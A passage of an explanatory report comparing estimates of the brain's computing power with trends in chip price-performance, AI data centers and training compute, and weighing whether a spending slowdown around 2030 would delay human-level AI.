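Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) estimated how much computing power it would take to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Their figures, as Carlsmith reports them, start at 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of the average activity of groups of neurons. A network of individual spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s. Including the metabolome, the chemicals involved in the cells' metabolism, would raise this to 10^25, and tracking the states of protein complexes would raise it to 10^27. Simulating the random behavior of single molecules would take 10^43.

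These are estimates of the computation needed to copy the brain's machinery at a chosen level of detail, and a machine might match the brain's performance without copying most of it. The 10^43 figure therefore doesn't measure human intelligence, just as the computation needed to simulate every atom in a pocket calculator doesn't measure arithmetic. For most purposes, the disagreement is about how much detail to copy. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, attendees placed the necessary detail between spiking neurons and the metabolome, two levels whose computing requirements differ by a factor of ten million. The attendees weren't a representative sample of neuroscientists.

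The figures are rough. Carlsmith noticed that the one for spiking neurons seems inconsistent with the rest of the table. Its inputs are 10^15 components, 10 FLOP each and 1,000 time steps a second, which multiply to 10^19 instead of 10^18.

### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method avoids the question of biological detail. It starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, finds out how much computing the job takes, and scales up. Moravec chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output leaves through about a million ganglion cells, whose fibers form the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion. From his work on robot vision, he knew that one such detection takes about 100 calculations, and he allowed ten detections a second for each fiber:

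10^6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The retina does much more than this. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to different levels of light, and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Carlsmith calls Moravec's estimate incomplete for this reason.

Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds further uncertainty. Moravec gave the retina's weight as 0.02 grams and treated the brain as 100,000 times larger to arrive at 10^14 calculations per second. Sarpeshkar gives 0.4 grams, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times heavier. Comparing neuron counts gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while comparing synapse counts gives 100,000 to a million. Applying Carlsmith's full range of factors to Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the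 brain.

Newer models give much higher estimates. Two groups trained neural networks to predict how ganglion cells respond to natural images, one using salamander cells and the other primate cells. At the same rate, computing the whole retina would take about 10^13 FLOP/s with the salamander model and 10^14 with the primate model. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

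It isn't clear how to extrapolate from such networks to a whole retina. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but nearly all of that goes into processing the image, and the same processing can be used to predict many cells. Carlsmith divided the computation among 2,500 cells, which comes to about 10^7 FLOP/s each. If he had divided it among the five to fifteen cells in a typical experiment, the figure per cell would have been about 200 times higher. The networks also appear to use more computation than necessary, since other networks can identify the objects in much larger color pictures with about the same amount. Carlsmith therefore treats the higher retina figures as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is too low.

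Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), starts with an image-recognition network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, using 10^9 FLOP per picture. At ten pictures a second, roughly the human pace, it would use 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle guess is that truly human performance would take a hundred times more, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task would occupy 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His other guesses widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

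Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up", and they deserve little weight. The visual cortex also handles prediction and responds to the animal's own movements, so it's doubtful that any fixed share of it can be assigned to naming objects. The calculation is useful mainly as a check on the mechanistic range. The estimate for the whole brain exceeds 10^17 only with Carlsmith's least favorable guesses, in which the task occupies 1% of the primary visual cortex (which handles early visual processing) and human performance takes a thousand times more computing than the network uses. He takes this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

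### What the brain's energy supply allows

Physics puts a price on some kinds of computing. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Converting this limit into FLOP/s requires assuming how many bits a FLOP erases. If each FLOP erases one bit, the ceiling is about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives a ceiling of about 10^21 FLOP/s for eight-bit arithmetic, and about 10^19 for the kind of arithmetic circuits in today's chips, which erase hundreds of bits per operation.

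These ceilings apply to a computer that runs on the brain's power and does standard arithmetic, but not strictly to the brain itself, which may do something quite different. In theory, a system can do very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. If the brain did that, a digital computer might need more FLOP/s to match it than these ceilings allow.

Many but not all of the experts Carlsmith spoke to were confident that the brain is nowhere near this limit. The best reasons come from how cells work. Laughlin and colleagues (1998), whom Carlsmith cites, estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Dividing 7 × 10^21 by those factors leaves about 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second, which is close to the mechanistic range. A bit isn't a FLOP, so the comparison is rough, but it makes a requirement of 10^21 FLOP/s look less plausible.

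### Comparing the brain's traffic with a supercomputer's

A computer needs to move data as well as process it, and engineers try to keep the two in balance. The communication method assumes that evolution struck a similar balance in the brain, so the brain's internal traffic is a clue to its computing power. AI Impacts expressed this traffic in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputer benchmark for how many links in a large network a machine can follow each second. If every spike through a synapse counts as following one link, the brain runs at about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. At the same ratio, the brain's computing power would be about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

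Carlsmith did not check this estimate in detail. It uses almost the same spike count as the mechanistic method, so it isn't an independent measurement of the brain. The new input is the ratio, which reflects the prices and habits of supercomputer designers, and nobody has shown that brains have the same ratio. Christiano made a looser comparison and judged that the brain's communication capacity was similar to or lower than that of a single V100 chip, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

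### The estimates together

Some of these figures count "calculations" or unspecified operations, so comparisons with FLOP/s are approximate.

| Basis of the estimate | Source | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses, 100 per second | Bostrom (1998) | 10^17 |
| Connections, 200 calculations per second each | Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10^16 |
| Spikes through synapses, 0.1 to 1 per second | Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 |
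| Signals through synapses, 10^16 per second at 1,000 calculations each | Kurzweil (2005), upper bound | 10^19 |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith | 2 × 10^21 |
| Dendrites and other parts of the neuron | Dettmers | 10^21 |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 |
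| Metabolome | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^27 |
| Behavior of single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^43 |
| Retina, edge and motion detection | Moravec, scaled up by Carlsmith | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, neural-network models | Carlsmith | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, image recognition | Carlsmith | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy supply and Landauer's principle | Carlsmith, ceiling | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
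| Communication, supercomputer ratio | AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication, comparison with one chip | Christiano | 10^14 or less |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. The first figure is in the middle of his mechanistic range. It is lower than several of the other estimates because he trusts the spike count most and finds the arguments that the count is too high more convincing than those that it is too low.

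The single figure of 10^15 makes this conclusion look more certain than it is. Even if 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, the chance that it is too little could still be almost one half. 10^21 is a million times larger, a gap of about twenty doublings of hardware.

### Why the evidence is far from settled

Neuroscientists can't yet make the measurements that would decide between these figures. They have no reliable way to record everything that arrives at a neuron's synapses in a living animal, so they can't tell which neuron models would reproduce its output. Most of what they know about how dendrites work in detail comes from tissue in a dish. In most parts of the brain, they also don't know what task a circuit performs, which makes it hard to judge when a model of it is good enough. Even basic counts have been wrong. Textbooks long gave the ratio of glia to neurons as ten to one,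 but it turned out to be about one to one.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but according to Carlsmith, no one had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle. Even on the highest estimates above, at 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, 302 neurons would need about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is well within the capacity of one V100.

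Better recordings might not be enough either. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and alter every part. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information.

With so little direct evidence, experts' answers depend heavily on where they place the burden of proof. Some start from simple neuron models that have had some success and want evidence before adding detail, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Several told Carlsmith that opinions on the question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling or from the tradition a researcher trained in. He did not try to interview a representative sample, and he suspects that the experts he reached were more sympathetic than average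 to low estimates.

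## How fast computing power has grown, and what could slow it

How soon a machine matches any of these brain estimates depends on how fast hardware improves. Moore's law concerns only the number of transistors on a chip, though people often use the name for hardware improvement in general. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Price-performance and the size of the largest machines are separate trends. A better design can raise price-performance without smaller transistors, and a buyer with enough money can double the size of a machine without any technical progress.

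### Chips and prices

Transistor density has recently grown more slowly than Moore forecast. According to Nvidia's specifications, its 2017 V100 chip has 21.1 billion transistors on 815 square millimeters, and its 2022 H100 has 80 billion on 814. That is a 3.8-fold increase in five years, or a doubling every 2.6 years, though comparing two chips gives only a rough measurement.

Chip speed has grown faster than transistor density. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's fastest data-center chip doubled every 1.3 years from 2007 to 2025. Much of this growth came from changes in chip design. Nvidia first switched to 16-bit hardware and then, in 2017, began adding tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole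 blocks of numbers at once. Together, these changes raised 16-bit speed about tenfold.

Launch prices of the same chips rose by 22.7% a year, so buyers paid for part of the gain in speed. Together, the two rates imply that speed per dollar doubled about every 2.2 years.

Estimates of growth depend heavily on which chips are counted. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed per chip grew 36% a year, compared with 69% for Nvidia's fastest. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that studies with low figures give too much weight to hardware that few people use and wrongly separate tensor-core speeds from the rest.

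The newest price-performance figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. It divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, so popular chips count for more. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). An older Epoch AI study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found a doubling time of 2.46 years for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021.

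It's too early to conclude that the trend has sped up, because the newer series covers only twelve quarters. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the result depends heavily on one change of chip generation. A longer comparison gives a similar rate, with Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offering about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 of 2016. But that comparison begins just before tensor cores arrived, so it includes a one-time gain from their introduction.

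### How precision changes the count

The number of operations a chip performs each second depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Scientific supercomputers mostly use 64 bits, enough for about 16 significant digits. AI developers train models with 16 bits or fewer and can run some finished models with 4. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, and going down from 64 bits often increases it by much more.

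A supercomputer's reported speed can depend heavily on the precision of its arithmetic. Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, performs 3.17 × 10^17 operations per second at 64 bits, 2 × 10^19 at 8 bits and 4 × 10^19 at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The 4-bit figure is 126 times the 64-bit figure.

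Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. "Huang's law", a claim about GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, compares the 16-bit speed of older chips with the 4-bit speed of newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. The speed gains from using fewer bits are also limited, because a number needs at least one bit.

Epoch accounts for differences in numerical precision by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A forecaster who wants a 16-bit speed can divide the result by 16.

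### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one brain, by 2020. Epoch AI's figures imply that $1,000 worth of the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip that year, performed about 2.4 × 10^13 operations per second at 16 bits, based on the estimated price around the time the chip began shipping in volume. Gaming cards were better value. Nvidia launched the RTX 3080 in 2020 at $699 with a rated speed of about 3 × 10^13 at 32 bits, so $1,000 bought about 4 × 10^13. On either measure, Kurzweil's projection was too high by a factor of a few hundred.

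By the end of 2025, the average $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10^13 operations per second at 16 bits, or 1.8 × 10^14 at 8 bits. The same amount spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.3 × 10^14 at 16 bits, but Epoch prices that chip at what Google pays its suppliers, and outside buyers would probably pay more.

If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations per second at 16 bits in about 2037, seventeen years later than Kurzweil predicted. Epoch's confidence interval gives a range of 2035 to 2041. The same trend reaches Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 at about the end of 2031, and the 10^14 that Kurzweil adopted in 2024 in 2026. Whether Kurzweil was roughly right therefore depends more on his lower estimate of the brain's computing power than on any change in hardware since 2020.

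These are all peak speeds for the chip alone. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that the purchase prices in its chart exclude electricity, cooling and buildings.

### The largest machines

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Japan's K computer was the first machine on the list to pass 10^16 FLOP/s, in November 2011, about a year after Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach that speed. The American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in mid-2022. Owners don't have to submit results, so an unlisted machine may have reached these speeds earlier.

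The top speed rose about a hundredfold between those two machines, doubling every nineteen months. Since then it has doubled only once. The November 2026 list (TOP500, 2026) ranks China's LineShine first at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, twice Frontier's original score. The ten fastest machines were the same as in June. Only 27 of the 500 were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993.

Most of the hardware has gone to machines outside this list, so the list alone makes growth in large machines look stalled. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) blames companies building AI data centers, which are buying so much memory and so many other components that supercomputer builders struggle to get them.

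Epoch AI measures AI data centers in H100-equivalents, where one H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. The largest site had 80,000 in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch calculates that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months. ITPro reports from Epoch's data that by November 2026 the two largest sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, had 2.12 million between them. The larger therefore had at least 1.06 million, or about 10^21 operations per second. If the builders keep to their schedules, Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million at the start of 2028, and the largest site's capacity will have kept doubling about every eight months.

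Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that matching one brain would require more than that speed. So the largest machines have probably reached hardware parity, at least in arithmetic, on nearly every estimate he took seriously. A $1,000 machine has reached it only on the lowest estimates.

| What doubles | Period | Precision | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, V100 to H100 | 2017 to 2022 | Not applicable | 2.6 years |
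| Performance per dollar, GPUs | 2006 to 2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips sold | 2023 to 2025 | Adjusted for bit width | 1.7 years |
| Fastest machine on the TOP500 list | 2011 to 2022 | 64-bit | 1.6 years |
| Fastest machine on the TOP500 list | 2022 to 2026 | 64-bit | 4 years |
| Largest AI data center | 2024 to 2026 | H100-equivalents | 7 months |

### Why training compute outran price-performance

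The training compute of leading language models has grown even faster than the largest data centers. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. The largest training run it knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers don't always publish such figures, so someone may well have completed a larger run.

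Improvements in computing power per dollar accounted for a factor of about 1.5 a year. The remaining factor of more than three came from bigger budgets, which bought bigger clusters of chips, and from running those clusters for longer.

The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown mostly because of higher spending. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that their performance had doubled every nine months and their cost every thirteen, which means that each year performance was multiplied by 2.5 and cost by 1.9. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for about two thirds of the growth and cheaper computing for the rest.

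Training runs have also grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Epoch thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute, which Epoch estimates at 4.8-fold a year, would slow to about 3.4-fold unless developers added hardware faster. Some developers already combine several clusters for one run, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

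Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026). Its spending has risen about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the companies that own most of the data centers, planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Some of that money is for things other than AI.

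### What could run short

**Power.** Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed per watt of Nvidia's best chips grew by 55% a year. If that continues and the largest site keeps doubling in computing capacity every seven months, its power demand will about double every year and exceed 20 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that all the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts today. Companies can spread the load over many sites, but they will still need new power plants, and large American ones have taken two to six years to build.

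Memory could slow the growth of computing power because a chip can only work on data that has reached it. In Nvidia's best chips, the rate at which data arrives from memory doubled every 2.7 years, growing about half as fast as the speed of 16-bit arithmetic, and the amount of memory per dollar grew by only 5.8% a year. Chips therefore spend more of their time waiting for data unless programmers find ways to reuse it.

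This also weakens the comparison with brains, since Carlsmith assumed that the computer never has to wait. Lux has 1.1 petabytes of GPU memory. If a simulated brain needs one byte for each of its 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, Lux could hold between one and eleven different brains. Its 8-bit arithmetic would be enough for 20,000 brains at 10^15 operations per second each. Identical copies could share some of the memory, and nobody knows whether one byte per synapse is the right amount.

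Production of AI chips has grown greatly since 2024, when TSMC of Taiwan made one to two million H100s for Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026, a single supplier, Broadcom, shipped Google TPU chips with as much combined computing capacity as two million H100s. But Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

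Chip supply leaves a lot of room for growth for the rest of the decade. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projects enough chips by 2030 for a training run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP. The low end is 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

The cost of data centers could slow the growth of computing power. The one at New Carlisle has cost about $35 billion. In June 2026 Epoch calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies can spend more than they take in for years, but only if they persuade lenders and shareholders that the investment will pay off.

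### The argument for a slowdown around 2030

Money seems to be the firmest of these limits, because spending that grows by 77% a year soon becomes a large share of the world economy. Four more years at that rate would take the four companies' capital spending from $725 billion to about $7 trillion in 2030, which is about 6% of today's world output of roughly $120 trillion. Another year would raise the share above 10%.

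Spending on computing eventually has to grow at closer to the pace of the economy. Most of the remaining growth in computing power will then come from better price-performance. A thousandfold increase in training compute takes a little over four years at fivefold annual growth, but about seventeen years at 1.5-fold annual growth.

If human-level AI has not arrived by about 2030, slower growth in training compute would make it less likely to arrive in any given year after that. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in training compute has a 10% chance of producing human-level AI if the earlier increases did not. The chance is then about 7% a year when compute grows fivefold annually, and just under 2% when it grows 1.5-fold. A forecaster should therefore expect human-level AI either fairly soon or, quite possibly, decades later.

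In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. At that pace, matching the increase from about six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. He also expects developers to run short of text. A model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP might need 400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than the roughly 240 trillion in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Developers can reuse text several times, which eases the shortage but doesn't end it.

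Growth could slow before the money runs out, because larger projects take longer and investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing stock adds about a year between planning a project and using the resulting model. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes half a year, and building a data center takes one to two years. An investment of $300 billion might require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. The trend at the time would have given OpenAI a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030. Epoch's adjustment for longer lead times moves that to about 2035.

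The one-year figure is a best guess, and xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Epoch also assumed that OpenAI's computing grew 2.2-fold a year, but it now reports that the company's spending on computing is growing threefold a year. Lead times may slow growth, but they had not slowed OpenAI's spending by late 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown sooner, predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (2026). Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with answers that a program can check. Ord thought developers could increase the computing for this about tenfold before it matched the amount used in the first stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Letting models work longer on each question also improves the answers, but the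 costs rise steeply. He expected these two uses of computing, along with new data centers, to sustain progress through 2026. He allowed that somebody might find a new method worth scaling.

One reply is that the spending may pay for itself. OpenAI argues that stronger models attract more users, whose payments fund the next round of computing. If AI systems begin to do a large share of the world's work, spending 6% of world output on them would not be absurd. But this reply assumes that the systems will become valuable enough before investors lose patience, which is much of what the forecast is supposed to establish.

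Developers could also expand their training computing faster than the world's supply of AI computing grows, but only for a while. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of that supply in 2025, so they could take a larger share. They could also move some of their own capacity from serving customers to training, though this is harder when customer demand is growing faster than supply, as Epoch suspected it was in May 2026.

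### How long the delay might be

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries to estimate how much a slowdown in computing growth would delay gains in AI ability. It measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

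In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and efficiency improves as developers spend computing on experiments. Ideas may get harder to find as the field advances. If A is efficiency, E is computing for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower growth in computing therefore hits twice, once through smaller training runs and once through fewer experiments. Whitfill and colleagues add the observation that horizons and computing both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and conclude that

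growth rate of the horizon = constant × growth rate of computing.

If growth in computing halves, so does growth in the horizon.

They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which computing power grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Models that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Models that complete them 80% of the time are delayed by seven years. The delay is longer because that milestone is further off, so more of the progress toward it happens at the slower pace.

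As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Algorithms barely change within a family, so their forecasting model predicts a straight line between the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of the horizon. The data fit the line well, with some leveling off at the high end. Two families are weak evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s, and Whitfill and colleagues don't call the result decisive.

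The projections are also out of date. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024, so the milestones could arrive earlier than projected, with or without a slowdown. More of the progress would then come before 2028, so a slowdown would probably delay the milestones less.

### Whether better algorithms can compensate

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given performance. If their efficiency triples in a year, the same hardware can achieve what would have taken three times as much hardware a year earlier.

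In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of five to fourteen months. That is an improvement of about 2.8-fold a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Whitfill and colleagues estimated about 3.5-fold a year.

The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level. Those figures are a poor guide to training, because developers can cut the price of running a model by making it smaller, buying cheaper hardware or accepting lower profits.

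Suppose algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year. Their product would grow 5.25-fold a year, down from 17.5-fold. Measured in doublings, that is 58% of the former pace. Without algorithmic progress, growth would fall to a quarter of its former pace. Steady algorithmic progress would therefore turn a sharp slowdown into a moderate one, but would not cancel it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, similarly judged in 2022 that gains in hardware and algorithms were unlikely to fully offset slower growth in computing.

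The disagreement is mostly about whether algorithms would keep improving at the old rate. In Whitfill and colleagues' model they would not, because experiments need computing, and overall progress would also fall to a quarter of its former pace. If good ideas depend more on the number and skill of researchers, algorithms could keep improving after growth in computing slows. An appendix adds human researchers to the model, and a growing workforce then makes up part of the loss. Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that hiring would slow along with computing, in which case the original result stands. They also assume that AI systems will not do enough of the research to keep algorithms improving without more hardware.

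## Why equal computing power does not mean equal ability

Although the largest AI data centers have probably reached hardware parity, nobody had shown by late 2026 that any system running in them could do every intellectual task a capable person can. Anyone who treats parity as a step towards human-level AI relies on the doubtful assumptions that a brain has a definite equivalent in FLOP/s and that somebody will find the right software.

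### What "equivalent" means

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is an amount of computing power that would probably be enough to perform the brain's tasks, not a measurement of the brain. He compared his estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many would be enough for a new one. If the old bridge were steel, an engineer could still work out that, say, 100,000 bricks would be enough to cross the same river. But nobody could say how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge without first deciding what the bricks have to match. Carlsmith thinks that asking for the FLOP/s equivalent to a brain has the same flaw.

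In his full report, Carlsmith distinguishes four things that people might mean by the brain's equivalent:

- The FLOP/s it takes to perform the brain's tasks by any method at all. Studying the brain can't settle this, because the brain is only one example of a system that performs them.
- The FLOP/s it takes to perform them in a brain-like way. Somebody then has to decide how brain-like is enough, and any choice looks arbitrary.
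- The FLOP/s that a program would use if engineers could realistically find or train it. This depends on the engineers' methods as well as on the tasks.
- The rating the brain would get if it were a computer that people had built. Carlsmith suspects that this either collapses into one of the first two meanings or raises problems of its own.

The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power the software that people can find would use, and brain anatomy is a poor guide to that. Early programs might be inefficient and use far more than the 10^15 FLOP/s estimated for the brain, or they might use less because engineers, unlike evolution, can redesign a system from scratch. Paul Christiano expected the brain to use most of its resources almost optimally for at least some tasks. If he is right, the brain's figure is close to the minimum for those tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate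 the claim.

Carlsmith's computing budget is also for one task at a time. It has to be enough for Einstein's physics and enough for a great novelist's prose, but not for a single "superbrain" that performs at the human peak in everything.

### What FLOP/s leaves out

Real machines also have to wait for data from memory, and Carlsmith recognized that factors other than arithmetic often limit AI systems and brain models. The brain has an advantage here because it keeps long-term memories in the same tissue that does the computing, whereas a standard computer fetches data from a separate memory.

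The brain also uses very little energy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* estimated that 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 instances of a brain-sized network at about a kilowatt each, making them about 100 times less efficient than the brain. The commenter thought this hardly mattered, because human workers cost tens of thousands of times more than the energy they use. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, each instance would cost ten cents an hour to power. Energy could limit how many artificial workers the world can run, but it isn't a great obstacle to running the first one. The commenter thought the missing ingredient was knowledge of the brain's algorithms.

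Two systems with equal FLOP/s can also differ in whether they keep learning. A person's synapses change throughout life, but developers usually fix a language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. The model can use material it is given, such as the earlier part of a conversation, but loses it when the conversation ends unless someone stores it and supplies it again. Continued learning takes extra computation, but the main difficulty is that learning new material tends to make neural networks lose some of what they learned earlier. Engineers have only partial remedies for this.

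### Kurzweil's route to the software

Kurzweil expected strong AI about ten years after brain-like hardware because he thought researchers could develop the software only once they had fast computers (Dettmers, 2015, *Brain vs deep learning singularity*). Dettmers saw some support for this in the history of neural networks, where good ideas from the 1990s were impractical until graphics chips made them fast enough to use. When O'Keefe asked Kurzweil how long a working artificial brain would take, he answered that "both hardware and software are progressing exponentially" (O'Keefe, 2013, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*).

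He expected much of the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and argued in his 2005 book that every part of that effort was accelerating, including improvements in scanner resolution.

The argument's weak point is the step from brain scans to models of the brain. If scanners improve a thousandfold, researchers may get a thousand times more data, but their understanding of the brain won't necessarily improve as much.

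### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed this step in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They wrote that Kurzweil's timeline would require "a massive acceleration of our scientific progress" in understanding the brain. They expected progress to slow instead, because of what they called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so each further advance takes more work.

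They thought the brain would be especially hard to simulate. A computer has billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. Even a complete map of those structures would not be enough. To simulate a bird's flight, they wrote, a programmer needs to know both the bird's anatomy and how its parts work together. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

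AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs the argument around three routes to the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, and building something equivalent from scratch. The argument works only if all three are too slow. Allen and Greaves dismissed building from scratch because AI programs had always been brittle. A program that played excellent chess could not use that skill in any other game. This was a fair description of AI in 2011, but the premise depended more than the others on the methods of the day.

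### Kurzweil's reply

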